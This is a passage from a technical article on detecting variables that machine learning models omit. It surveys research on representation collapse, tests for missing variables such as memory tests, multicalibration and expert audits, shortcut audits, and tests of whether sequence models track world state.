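where d is a distance, measured between inputs on the outside and between representations in the middle. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from having huge effects. In practice, researchers approximate this with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and a limit on how much any layer can stretch its input.

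With the constraint, both deep kernel methods that van Amersfoort and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on the house numbers. But the researchers also changed the network's architecture between the two conditions, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that a Gaussian process isn't necessary. They matched an ensemble of five networks on several tests by measuring how densely the training features surround a new input.

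Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, confirmed that the constraint reduces collapse but found that it also makes predictions less accurate under distribution shift. On harder tasks, such as those using tissue images, it did not significantly improve detection. They suggest that a network forced to keep features irrelevant to its task may start using them. For example, a digit classifier that has to keep colour does worse when the colours change.

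In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether uncertainty scores could separate correct predictions from wrong ones as conditions changed. In a driving simulation with changing light and rain, class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.854. The density method of Mukhoti and colleagues had 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. An input can be far from the training data and still easy to classify, and the density score does not depend on the classifier's answer.

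Postels and colleagues also found that a stronger distance constraint did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates. They suspect the cause is the choice of distance, which compares images pixel by pixel. In Geirhos and colleagues' X-ray example, the metal token that identified a hospital covers few pixels, so an X-ray with the token is very close to the same X-ray without it. The constraint then guarantees only a tiny change in the representation, which ordinary differences between patients could hide.

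### Reconstructing the input

Another way to discourage collapse is to add a second network trained to rebuild the input from the representation. Charpentier and colleagues found that this does not prevent collapse, and in their toy examples, features that were useless for the classification could still disappear completely. Reconstruction helped slightly on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. These results fit the earlier calculation for the parcel robot, in which a reconstruction loss gives little weight to anything that covers a small part of the picture.

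Postels and colleagues got a more favourable result on digits that they gradually rotated. Of the four methods they varied, only the reconstruction-based one gave clearly better uncertainty estimates as they strengthened it. But it was worse than plain class probabilities at recognising errors in street scenes, both on corrupted photographs and in the driving simulation.

### A second detector on a separate representation

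In the last row of the table on domains, Yang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter measures how far a picture's frozen DINOv2 features are from those of the training pictures and rejects any picture farther away than 99% of the training set. Pictures that pass go on to a detector that uses the classifier's features. The argument about shared representations doesn't apply to the filter, because two pictures with identical classifier features can have different DINOv2 features.

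The filter requires a second network at run time and rejects about 1% of legitimate pictures by design. It also depends on clean training data. In a set of rock photographs, outliers such as a marble countertop raised the threshold so much that the filter only reduced FPR@95 on other domains from 61.8% to 52.5%. Rejecting 2% of the training set instead of 1% reduced it to 27.9%.

New classes from the same domain remain hard, at 65.2% in the table. Larger general-purpose networks may help, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds detectors from frozen features alone, without labels. But frozen features also omit information. Li and colleagues estimated the best result a set of features allows by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no real detector could do. Even with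 the largest version of DINOv2, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the familiar ones.

A filter of this kind also detects only unusual inputs, and p(u|z) can change without producing any. Suppose the second representation contains both the cue and the cause from the worked example. Every new case is still one of four combinations that occurred in training. The two rarer combinations each made up 2.5% of the training cases, so a filter that rejects the most unusual 1% would accept all four. The change is visible only across many cases, as the share in which cue and cause disagree rises from 5% to 50%. If nobody recorded the cause, no representation of the inputs contains it, and the change is visible only in the outcomes.

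## Testing recorded data for a missing variable

A dropped variable that affects the outcome often leaves a pattern in a model's errors, so recorded data can reveal some omissions before conditions change. To find the pattern, we need information the model didn't use. In a time series, past values of the kept variables may be enough. Otherwise we need another recorded variable, or the judgement of someone who saw more of each case.

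### Checking whether the past improves the forecast

If the kept variables have closure, then once their present values are known, their past values don't help predict their future. We can check this without knowing what the missing variable might be.

Suppose many objects move along a line at one step per second, half of them always to the left and half always to the right, and an object's position gives no clue to its direction. From the current position xₜ, the next position is equally likely to be one step lower or one step higher, so the best forecast is xₜ itself. It is always wrong by one step, which gives an error variance of 1. Two successive positions reveal the direction, and the forecast

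xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

is exact, with an error variance of 0. The improvement shows that position alone leaves something out, even though nobody recorded the velocity.

Boyen, Friedman and Koller (1999), in *Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems*, used this idea to search for hidden variables. Their algorithm learns which past and present values of the recorded variables help to predict each variable's next value. Wherever a past value still helps, the algorithm adds a hidden variable to carry that value forward. It then re-estimates the model and searches again.

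One study measured the average number of bits needed to encode each time step of unseen data, where fewer bits mean better prediction. For medical readings from a patient with sleep apnoea, a model that used only the present readings needed 1.892 bits. Allowing links from earlier times reduced this to 1.704, so the earlier readings held useful information that the present ones lacked. After two rounds of adding hidden variables, the model needed 1.710 bits. The search had detected that the model needed memory, but the hidden variables it built predicted no better than the earlier readings themselves.

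A memory test can find only omitted variables whose effects persist. On share prices, the algorithm found few hidden variables, because most of the correlations were between shares on the same day. A change of mood that moved many prices one day and disappeared the next would not make prices depend on their history. The test would also miss the lamp in the parcel example, because it varies at random from one parcel to the next.

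The test can also give a positive result when no variable is missing. If a thermometer has random errors, earlier readings help average them out, even when temperature is the only variable that matters. A positive result therefore means the current reading isn't enough, and someone still has to find out why.

### The Markov Violation Score

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) reduces the test to a single number for agents that learn by trial and error. It computes this number from the agent's observations and actions over time.

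1. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. Subtract the forest's predictions from what happened. For each time step, use only the trees that did not train on it.
3. Fit two linear models to these errors on the first 70% of the data. One receives the current observation and action, and the other also receives the two previous pairs.
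4. Compare the squared errors of the two linear models on the last 30%:

score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

Negative values count as 0. Ideally, the objects on the line would score 1, because history removes all the remaining error. The forest accounts for curved relationships, which a linear model could mistake for dependence on the past.

Mysore tested the score on 16 combinations of a simulated control task and a learning algorithm. After training each agent, Mysore added noise to its recorded observations:

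zₜ = α zₜ₋₁ + fresh noise

Noise persists longer when α is larger, so Mysore expected the score to rise with α. The score rose significantly in 7 combinations, fell significantly in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. The results matched the expectation best for a simulated running robot with 17 sensor readings, where the rank correlation between α and the score reached 0.78. For a pendulum with three readings, the correlation was as low as −0.76.

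Mysore's explanation is that when there are few readings and the agent moves very regularly, the forest can learn the noise along with the motion, which leaves nothing for the linear models to detect. The number of readings can't be the only cause, though, because the score rose for both algorithms on a task with four readings and fell for one of the three algorithms on a walking robot with 17.

Part of the fall may also be real. The forest receives only the present observation and action, so unless it has memorised the recording, the present was enough to predict whatever the forest predicted. More persistent noise can make earlier readings less useful. Suppose a quantity with variance 1 keeps 90% of its value at each step, apart from random changes, and a sensor adds noise with variance 1. If the noise is independent at each step, using the two previous readings as well reduces the squared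 error of a linear forecast by about 9%, because they help to average out the noise. If the noise also keeps 90% of its value at each step, the signal and the noise fade at the same rate, and the earlier readings add nothing.

Either way, a low score doesn't rule out a problem. Agents trained with the most persistent noise did significantly worse than agents trained on clean observations in 13 of the 16 combinations, including several where the score had fallen.

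The result also depends on how the data were collected. In one experiment, Mysore hid the velocities in CartPole, a task where a moving cart must balance a pole. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained agent but 0.002 on data from random actions, although the same variables were missing. Mysore suggests that a trained agent stays in a narrow range of states where velocity matters more. The omission was serious, because an agent without the velocities earned an average reward of 43, compared with 500 for an agent that also received the two previous observations.

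*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) describes a related test that compares two estimates of future reward, one of which relies more heavily on the assumption that the present observation is enough. The estimates match when the agent observes the full state. They may also match when something is missing, but if any way of behaving would make them differ, small random changes to the agent's behaviour almost certainly will. A memory test is therefore worth repeating on data gathered in different ways.

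### Comparing the errors with unused variables

When the data contain a variable that the model doesn't use, we can test that variable by looking at the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the predictions. If the variable adds nothing to what the model already takes into account, the average residual is zero at each value of the variable.

In the worked example with a cue and a cause, suppose someone recorded the cause u in a column that the predictor never received. When u is 1, the outcome is also 1. The predictor gives this outcome a probability of 95% in the 95% of cases where the cue is right, and 5% in the rest. The average residual is

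0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

When u is 0, the average is −0.095. Sorting the cases by u reveals the omission, although the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall.

When there are many unused variables, a second model can search them. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) train an auditor, such as a small decision tree, to predict a classifier's residuals from a modest set of labelled cases. If the auditor's predictions still correlate with the residuals on fresh cases, the classifier has missed something. The test needs fresh cases because a flexible auditor can also fit noise. Kim and colleagues then use the auditor's findings to correct the classifier. In their tests, this improved accuracy for groups such as black women, even when the auditor did not receive race or gender, as long as other features correlated with them.

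On photographs of faces, the audit worked better when the auditor received features from a separate network, trained without labels to reconstruct the images, than when it received the classifier's own representation. We would expect this if the classifier had dropped some of the information needed to explain its errors.

A residual can average zero over a group while the predictions are wrong for most of its members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that assigns the same low probability of repayment to everyone in a poor community. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the usual check finds no error, but the lender turns away the members who would have repaid.

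Their stricter condition, multicalibration, covers every group S in a large collection and every predicted value v. In terms of outcomes, it requires

| average of y, among members of S with prediction v, − v | ≤ α

where α is now a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, and each must be identifiable from recorded attributes by a rule of limited complexity, such as a combination of four attributes. In the worked example, consider the cases where the predictor gives a 95% probability that y is 1. If u is 1, the outcome is always 1, a gap of 5 percentage points. If u is 0, the outcome is always 0, a gap of 95 points. The average over all cases with the same u showed a gap of only 9.5 points.

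The multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value that break the condition, shifts those predictions by the size of the gap, and repeats until it finds no more. Correcting a gap g in a share q of all cases lowers the mean squared error by q × g². For example, correcting a gap of 0.2 in 5% of cases lowers it by 0.002. Each correction lowers the error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. The number of labelled cases required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups require only about twice as many cases as a thousand. Computing time, however, generally grows in proportion to the number of groups.

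The groups must not depend on the outcomes, because even the best possible predictor would underrate a group made up only of people who happened to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also warn that the recorded attributes may be too limited for the guarantee to mean much. If the lender records only which community people live in, no test of this kind can identify which members would repay.

For a system that changes over time, the corresponding test is to predict each variable's next value with and without a candidate. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, measure how much the candidate i helps by the average of

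log [ p(next value | all variables) / p(next value | all variables except i) ]

They keep the candidate if this average exceeds a threshold. In their example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock, the next angle of door A depends only on door A and the robot's action, so the test should remove door B and the clock. In their simulations, models that kept only the necessary variables predicted about as well in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. In some of the more complex settings, the accuracy of models that used every variable fell by 60–90%.

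This method assumes that the recorded variables contain the full state, so it can shorten the list but can't show that the list is complete. It also assumes that no variable duplicates another. If two columns always matched, removing either one would lose no information, so the test would classify both as unnecessary.

### Using experts to detect unrecorded information

An expert may have seen a variable that is missing from the recorded data. Comparing the expert's accuracy with a model's won't show whether this is so, because an expert can have extra information and use the rest badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that works even when the expert is less accurate overall. The test looks at cases with identical recorded inputs, which any model using those inputs must treat alike. If the expert's judgements still predict the outcomes among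 such cases, the expert is using information the inputs don't contain.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. A case counted as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and then readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of cases were serious.

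| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other cases sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple cutoff made more correct decisions than the physicians, which might seem to justify automating the choice. To find out whether the physicians still knew something extra, Alur and colleagues did the following:

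1. They paired patients who had the same values for all nine inputs.
2. Within each pair, they swapped the two admission decisions with a probability of one half, then counted the errors across all pairs.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

If the physicians had no useful extra information, their real decisions would typically be no more accurate than shuffled ones. A swap changes the number of errors only when the two patients in a pair had different decisions and different outcomes. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. Without extra information, adding and removing errors would be equally likely, so the chance of a split at least this favourable to the physicians is less than one in ten billion.

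The test doesn't identify the missing variable. One candidate is blood thinner use, which makes severe bleeding more likely but is not among the nine inputs.

The admission decision might also affect whether a patient is counted as a serious case. An admitted patient can be counted because they received urgent treatment in hospital, whereas a patient sent home is counted only if they die or are readmitted. This could create some of the link between decisions and outcomes. Alur and colleagues argue that this is much less of a problem because specialists, not the emergency physicians, usually decide on the urgent treatment, and because the data include readmissions.

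Identical inputs are rare when there are many variables, and almost nonexistent for images. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen class of models can't usefully tell apart. Within such a group S, every model f in the class must satisfy

| Cov(f(x), y) | ≤ α

so that none of their predictions has more than a weak linear relation to the outcome. They find these groups with the methods of multicalibration, then check whether expert judgements predict the outcome within each group.

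One test used 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition. Overall, the models and three radiologists were about equally good at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). Among the patients in this group who did not have the condition, the three radiologists correctly ruled it out in 19%, 43% and 48%, although they also missed some patients who did have it. The radiologists saw only the same X-rays, so the models failed to use information that was recorded in them. The labels came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers. The group was also defined using only the models' yes-or-no predictions, and their underlying probabilities might separate some of these patients.

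Another test in the same paper comes closer to detecting a missing variable. People guessed from photographs whether groups had succeeded in solving an escape room. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best group of human judges was right 67.3% of the time, against 72.2% for the algorithm. Yet human guesses predicted success even among photographs that the algorithm scored alike.

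Extra information doesn't always improve predictions by much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied the bleeding patients again. The 2,893 training patients fell into 669 mostly tiny groups, with identical inputs within each group. They replaced these with seven larger groups that small decision trees could hardly divide any further. Physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but adding them to the prediction only lowered the mean squared error on other patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement.

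A better prediction may not change what anyone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. Adding the radiologist's judgement substantially improved a chest X-ray model's probabilities on average. When both kinds of correct decision were worth the same, so that the best rule was to treat if the probability exceeded one half, the judgement would have changed the best action at least once in all 25 pairs. When correctly leaving a healthy patient untreated was worth five times as much as correctly treating a sick one, treatment required a probability above five sixths, and the judgement would have changed the best action in only 7 pairs. In the other 18, it had no value of information, in the sense used for the parcel example. An expert test can show that the model lacks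 a variable, but whether the variable is worth collecting depends on how much each kind of error matters.

### Omissions that leave no trace

All these tests need the dropped variable to vary among cases that have the same kept variables. Suppose every recorded object on the line had moved to the right. The rule "add one to the position" would forecast perfectly, and past positions would not improve the forecast. The rule would fail on the first object that moved left, and only then would the data reveal that velocity was missing.

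If each value of z in the data comes with only one value of u, then p(u|z) is 1 for that value of u and 0 for the others. The average that the model learns, p(y|z), then equals p(y|z,u) for every case in the data. The residuals give no evidence that u is missing, and recording u would not help. This happens when u was constant, as when one machine took all the scans, or when u always changed together with a kept variable. Experts can't reveal the omission from such data either, because knowing u would not have helped them predict any of these outcomes.

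A finite dataset also cannot prove that two variables always go together. If exceptions occur once in 1,000 cases, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 cases. Finding no exceptions in 3,000 cases therefore does not rule out rates below about one in 1,000.

When both variables are recorded and always agree, as in the worked example with 100% agreement, the data can't determine which one a model should use. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the wider problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The networks performed almost identically on ordinary test images but differed more on images from a type of camera absent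 from training.

Multicalibration can't distinguish a predictor that uses the cue from one that uses the cause, however many groups it covers, because the two have the same residuals on every recorded case. To distinguish them, someone has to find cases elsewhere in which the cue and the cause disagree, or produce such cases by deliberately changing an input.

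## Testing with altered inputs and diverging histories

An experimenter can often alter inputs so that a cue and a cause disagree. With models that read sequences, such as routes or game records, the experimenter can also compare predictions after two different histories that lead to the same situation. A model that keeps track of the situation should make the same predictions after both.

### Changing one variable or setting two in conflict

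The simplest test changes one variable u, leaves the rest of the input x as it was, and measures how far the output f moves:

average of | f(x with u changed) − f(x) |

An average of zero means the model ignored u in every case tried. Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test when they edited an image of an ostrich to give it three legs.

If experimenters record only a classifier's answers, they can wrongly conclude that it ignores a variable. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points of evidence for a class from a cue and 2 from the cause, then converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. A total of 5 gives 99.3%. If we reverse the cause so that it counts against the class, the total falls to 1 and the probability to 73%, but the classifier still chooses the same class.

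Reversing the cause also puts it in conflict with the cue, and the classifier follows the cue. A conflict test shows which feature has more weight, but the model may still be able to use the other feature. With the cue removed, this classifier would follow the cause with 88% confidence.

In the best-known conflict test, published in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Image networks of the time mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape.

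An edit can change more than the experimenter intended. For example, a pasted background leaves edges, and the model may respond to those. As a control, the experimenter can make an equally large edit that should have no effect and measure how much the output changes.

A text's form can also conflict with its content. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about misleading correlations between syntax and subject area in language models. If the geography questions in the training data mostly share one grammatical pattern, the pattern is a clue to the answer. To separate the effects of syntax and subject, an experimenter can fill the same pattern with words from another subject, or ask the same question in a different grammatical form.

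### Searching for inputs that the model can't tell apart

Editing requires someone to suspect a particular variable. A search for different inputs with the same representation can turn up omissions that nobody suspected.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made this search easy by building an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest when it chooses a class. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the leftover numbers from another, then ran the classifier backwards to get a new picture.

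The classifier gave the new picture exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first picture, but the new picture looked like the second. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary networks of its day, such as ResNet-18 at 30.4%. A slower search found similar pictures for an ordinary network, ResNet-152, but their scores matched only approximately.

Because the network is invertible, some picture must exist for every combination of scores and leftovers. Surprisingly, the leftovers determined nearly everything a person would notice. In a simpler test, the network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions.

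They trace the fault to the training loss. Write s for the scores and n for the leftovers. The information that a picture x holds about its label y splits into two parts:

I(x;y) = I(s;y) + I(n;y|s)

Ordinary training increases the information about the label in the network's scores. Once the scores predict the label on the training data, ordinary training no longer pushes the network to move further evidence into them from its remaining outputs. The proposed remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from those remaining outputs, while the main network is trained to make that classifier fail. An invertible network can't discard the evidence, so it has to move it into the scores. If a cue and a cause always agreed in training, this would push the network to keep both in the scores, but it wouldn't determine which one the network should follow when they disagree.

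Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the search to any network and any stage of its processing. A metamer is an input that differs physically from another but produces the same response. Their method has three steps:

1. Record a network's internal numbers at one stage for a natural picture or sound.
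2. Start from random noise and adjust it, little by little, until it produces nearly the same numbers at that stage.
3. Check that the match is far closer than between random pairs of natural inputs, and that the network assigns both to the same class.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks tested, people's accuracy was lower for metamers from later stages and close to chance for those from the last stages, while the networks recognised the metamers as well as the originals. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Two speech networks showed the same pattern with spoken words, as did networks trained without labels.

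A network that treats noise as a dog ignores information that people use. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, since such noise would rarely occur naturally. The pictures from the invertible network are more worrying because they resemble photographs of other objects. Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one model, and a second model could serve as a first check before anyone recruits human judges. In later work, *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the exploration of metamers.

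### Finding the smallest input that is enough

Another search removes as much of the input as possible while the model stays confident. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions with 95% of the picture masked. That left about 51 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, and people could see nothing meaningful in them.

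A masked picture is unlike anything in training, so a classifier's confidence in its label might be an accident of the masking. The ImageNet result is evidence against this. Pixels from the border were enough to train a classifier and to get correct answers on test pictures, so they carry real information about the labels in that dataset. The object is usually elsewhere in the picture, so the border is a likely shortcut.

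The search shows what input is enough for a prediction, but the model may rely on something different when it sees the full image. A classifier could use the whole animal and still make the same prediction from 51 pixels. One could test this by keeping those pixels, replacing the animal, and checking whether the prediction changes with it. Carter and colleagues found that combining several networks, or randomly hiding parts of the input during training, can reduce the problem.

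### Automated audits

Someone still has to look at the surviving pixels and say what they have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated that step for sound. Their audit needs only a classifier's outputs and no list of suspects:

1. Silence or mask short segments of a recording, each 100 milliseconds long, and learn which ones affect the classifier's output most.
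2. Keep the most important 10% and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe what remains, for 30 recordings in each class.
4. Have a language model condense each set of descriptions into five concepts per class, and keep a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

To test the audit, the researchers planted possible shortcuts in the training data. In one training set, for example, every recording of applause also contained laughter. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the companion sound. The accuracy in the table is the average of the share of target recordings classified correctly and the share of other recordings classified correctly.

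| Target and companion | Accuracy with companion | Accuracy without | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Nothing about clocks |

The other recordings were the same in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the target sound. For liquids, the share recognised fell by about 54 percentage points.

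The audit clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it returned "continuous sound", which might lead someone to listen and notice the wind. It also correctly did not flag the clock, which the classifier had not learned to use. But it returned odd concepts too, including "sneezing" for dogs and "explosion" for applause. Because Bolaños and colleagues knew what they had planted, they could dismiss these as mistakes by the audio-language models. An auditor without that knowledge would have to investigate each one.

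They also point out that classifiers trained without the companion sounds never produced the suspicious concepts. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the audit of those classifiers used recordings from their own training condition, as the design suggests, because those recordings contained no laughter to describe. The dog and clock pair is a better control, but it is only one pair. Auditing the clean classifier on recordings with laughter would show whether the audit reports what a classifier uses or merely what is audible.

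*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) separates several shortcuts within one image dataset. The method requires a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. It compares the image regions that three models rely on: the model under audit, a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, and a reference model trained on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced across labels. After subtracting what the reference model explains, the method looks for regions that the audited model and the attribute model both still emphasise. Those regions probably contribute to the shortcut.

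Earlier work averaged such maps over a whole dataset, which hides a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Achara and colleagues make a map for each picture and group similar ones. On five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin photographs, they found several patterns with different error rates, so an auditor can start with the groups that have the highest rates. Because the maps show only location, they can miss a shortcut in the same place as the real evidence.

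### Histories that should lead to the same predictions

The variable that a sequence model ignores may be part of the current state, such as a taxi's location after a series of turns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for systems with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to exactly one next state.

The usual test checks whether the model's next move is legal, which can reveal little about whether the model tracks the board. Consider a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but it proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones only after many more moves, so a test has to look further ahead.

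They therefore compare whole continuations. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. There are two tests:

- Compression uses two histories that end in the same state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
- Distinction uses two histories that end in different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that truly separate the states which the model also separates. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

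They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from slightly varied shortest paths, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
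|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent by either of the older measures, though the percentages for legal turns are rounded. The new tests reveal large differences between the models, with practical consequences. The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when random legal turns replaced 1% of its moves. The model trained on random walks produced valid routes 74% of the time even when random turns replaced 75% of its moves.

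Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually judged further clues differently depending on which set it had been given (its compression score was 0.21).

### A correct map that the model uses unreliably

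Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets and flyovers, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same model and disagreed with that conclusion.

The researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over many visits to each intersection to get a direction for it. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers replaced the one for the taxi's true position with the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from the false position. With directions for random intersections,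 it chose that move in 8%. Other tests recovered most of the streets.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to superposition. The 4,516 directions they found lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. A typical ride in training started 9 moves from its destination, compared with 32 in the test used to draw the map. Late in a long ride, if the goal is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, interference grows, and the model may act as if it were somewhere else.

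A model can get a low compression score even when it represents the current intersection correctly. The model's internal numbers gave the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, which lengthens the continuations, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

The score is sensitive to the length of the continuations. Suppose a model wrongly rejects one legal move in 1,000, independently each time, and the test tries 30 continuations of 20 moves. The pair passes only if the model accepts all 600 moves, which has a probability of 55%. With continuations of 60 moves, the probability falls to 17%. A low score can therefore come from rare errors over long continuations as well as from a missing variable.

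Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, so part of the failure comes from poor use of information the model has. But the models trained on shortest paths lacked much of the map. In one of them, only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard, and a probe for streets succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the random-walk model. For those models, the results of the behavioural and internal tests agree. Behavioural tests are good at revealing that something is wrong, but an internal test is needed to tell whether the model lacks the state or loses track of it.

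### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model may also predict its training task almost perfectly from variables that are useless for a related one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this by fine-tuning a model on a few examples of an invented task whose answers depend only on the true state, then recording its predictions for new inputs. They repeat this with many such tasks. If the model's representation matches the state, two inputs in the same state should always get the same prediction, and inputs in different states should often get different ones.

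They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. It found a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, while a model given the true state led to the correct law every time.

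In the board game Othello, they found that models tended to generalise alike across different boards that allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. This suggests that such models keep track of the legal next moves instead. A model trained to predict the next move has an immediate reason to separate boards only when their legal moves differ. But merging boards with the same legal moves breaks the condition for lumping states, because their legal moves can differ one move later.

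Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. The grouping was partly helpful there, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns doesn't immediately cause an illegal move. The directions were not identical, though, and the model could still tell nearly all the intersections apart.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of how it received its data. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It only partly succeeded, since a linear readout of position from those vectors had an R² of 0.86. The researchers used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to past positions during training, which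 kept small errors from building up.

What the new models learned then depended on how much history they received:

| Past positions supplied | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A model given 100 past positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but a model given only two has too little history for that and has to compute the force. The model with the longer history also predicted more accurately, so choosing a model by its test error would favour the one that fits an ellipse.

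Limiting the history is a hard remedy to generalise. The designers knew beforehand that two positions were the right number, because Newton's law determines the next position from the last two. Their evidence also comes from linear probes on a simplified version of the task. Fine-tuning the new models on forces, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues did with theirs, would be a stronger test.

### Training a model to keep the state

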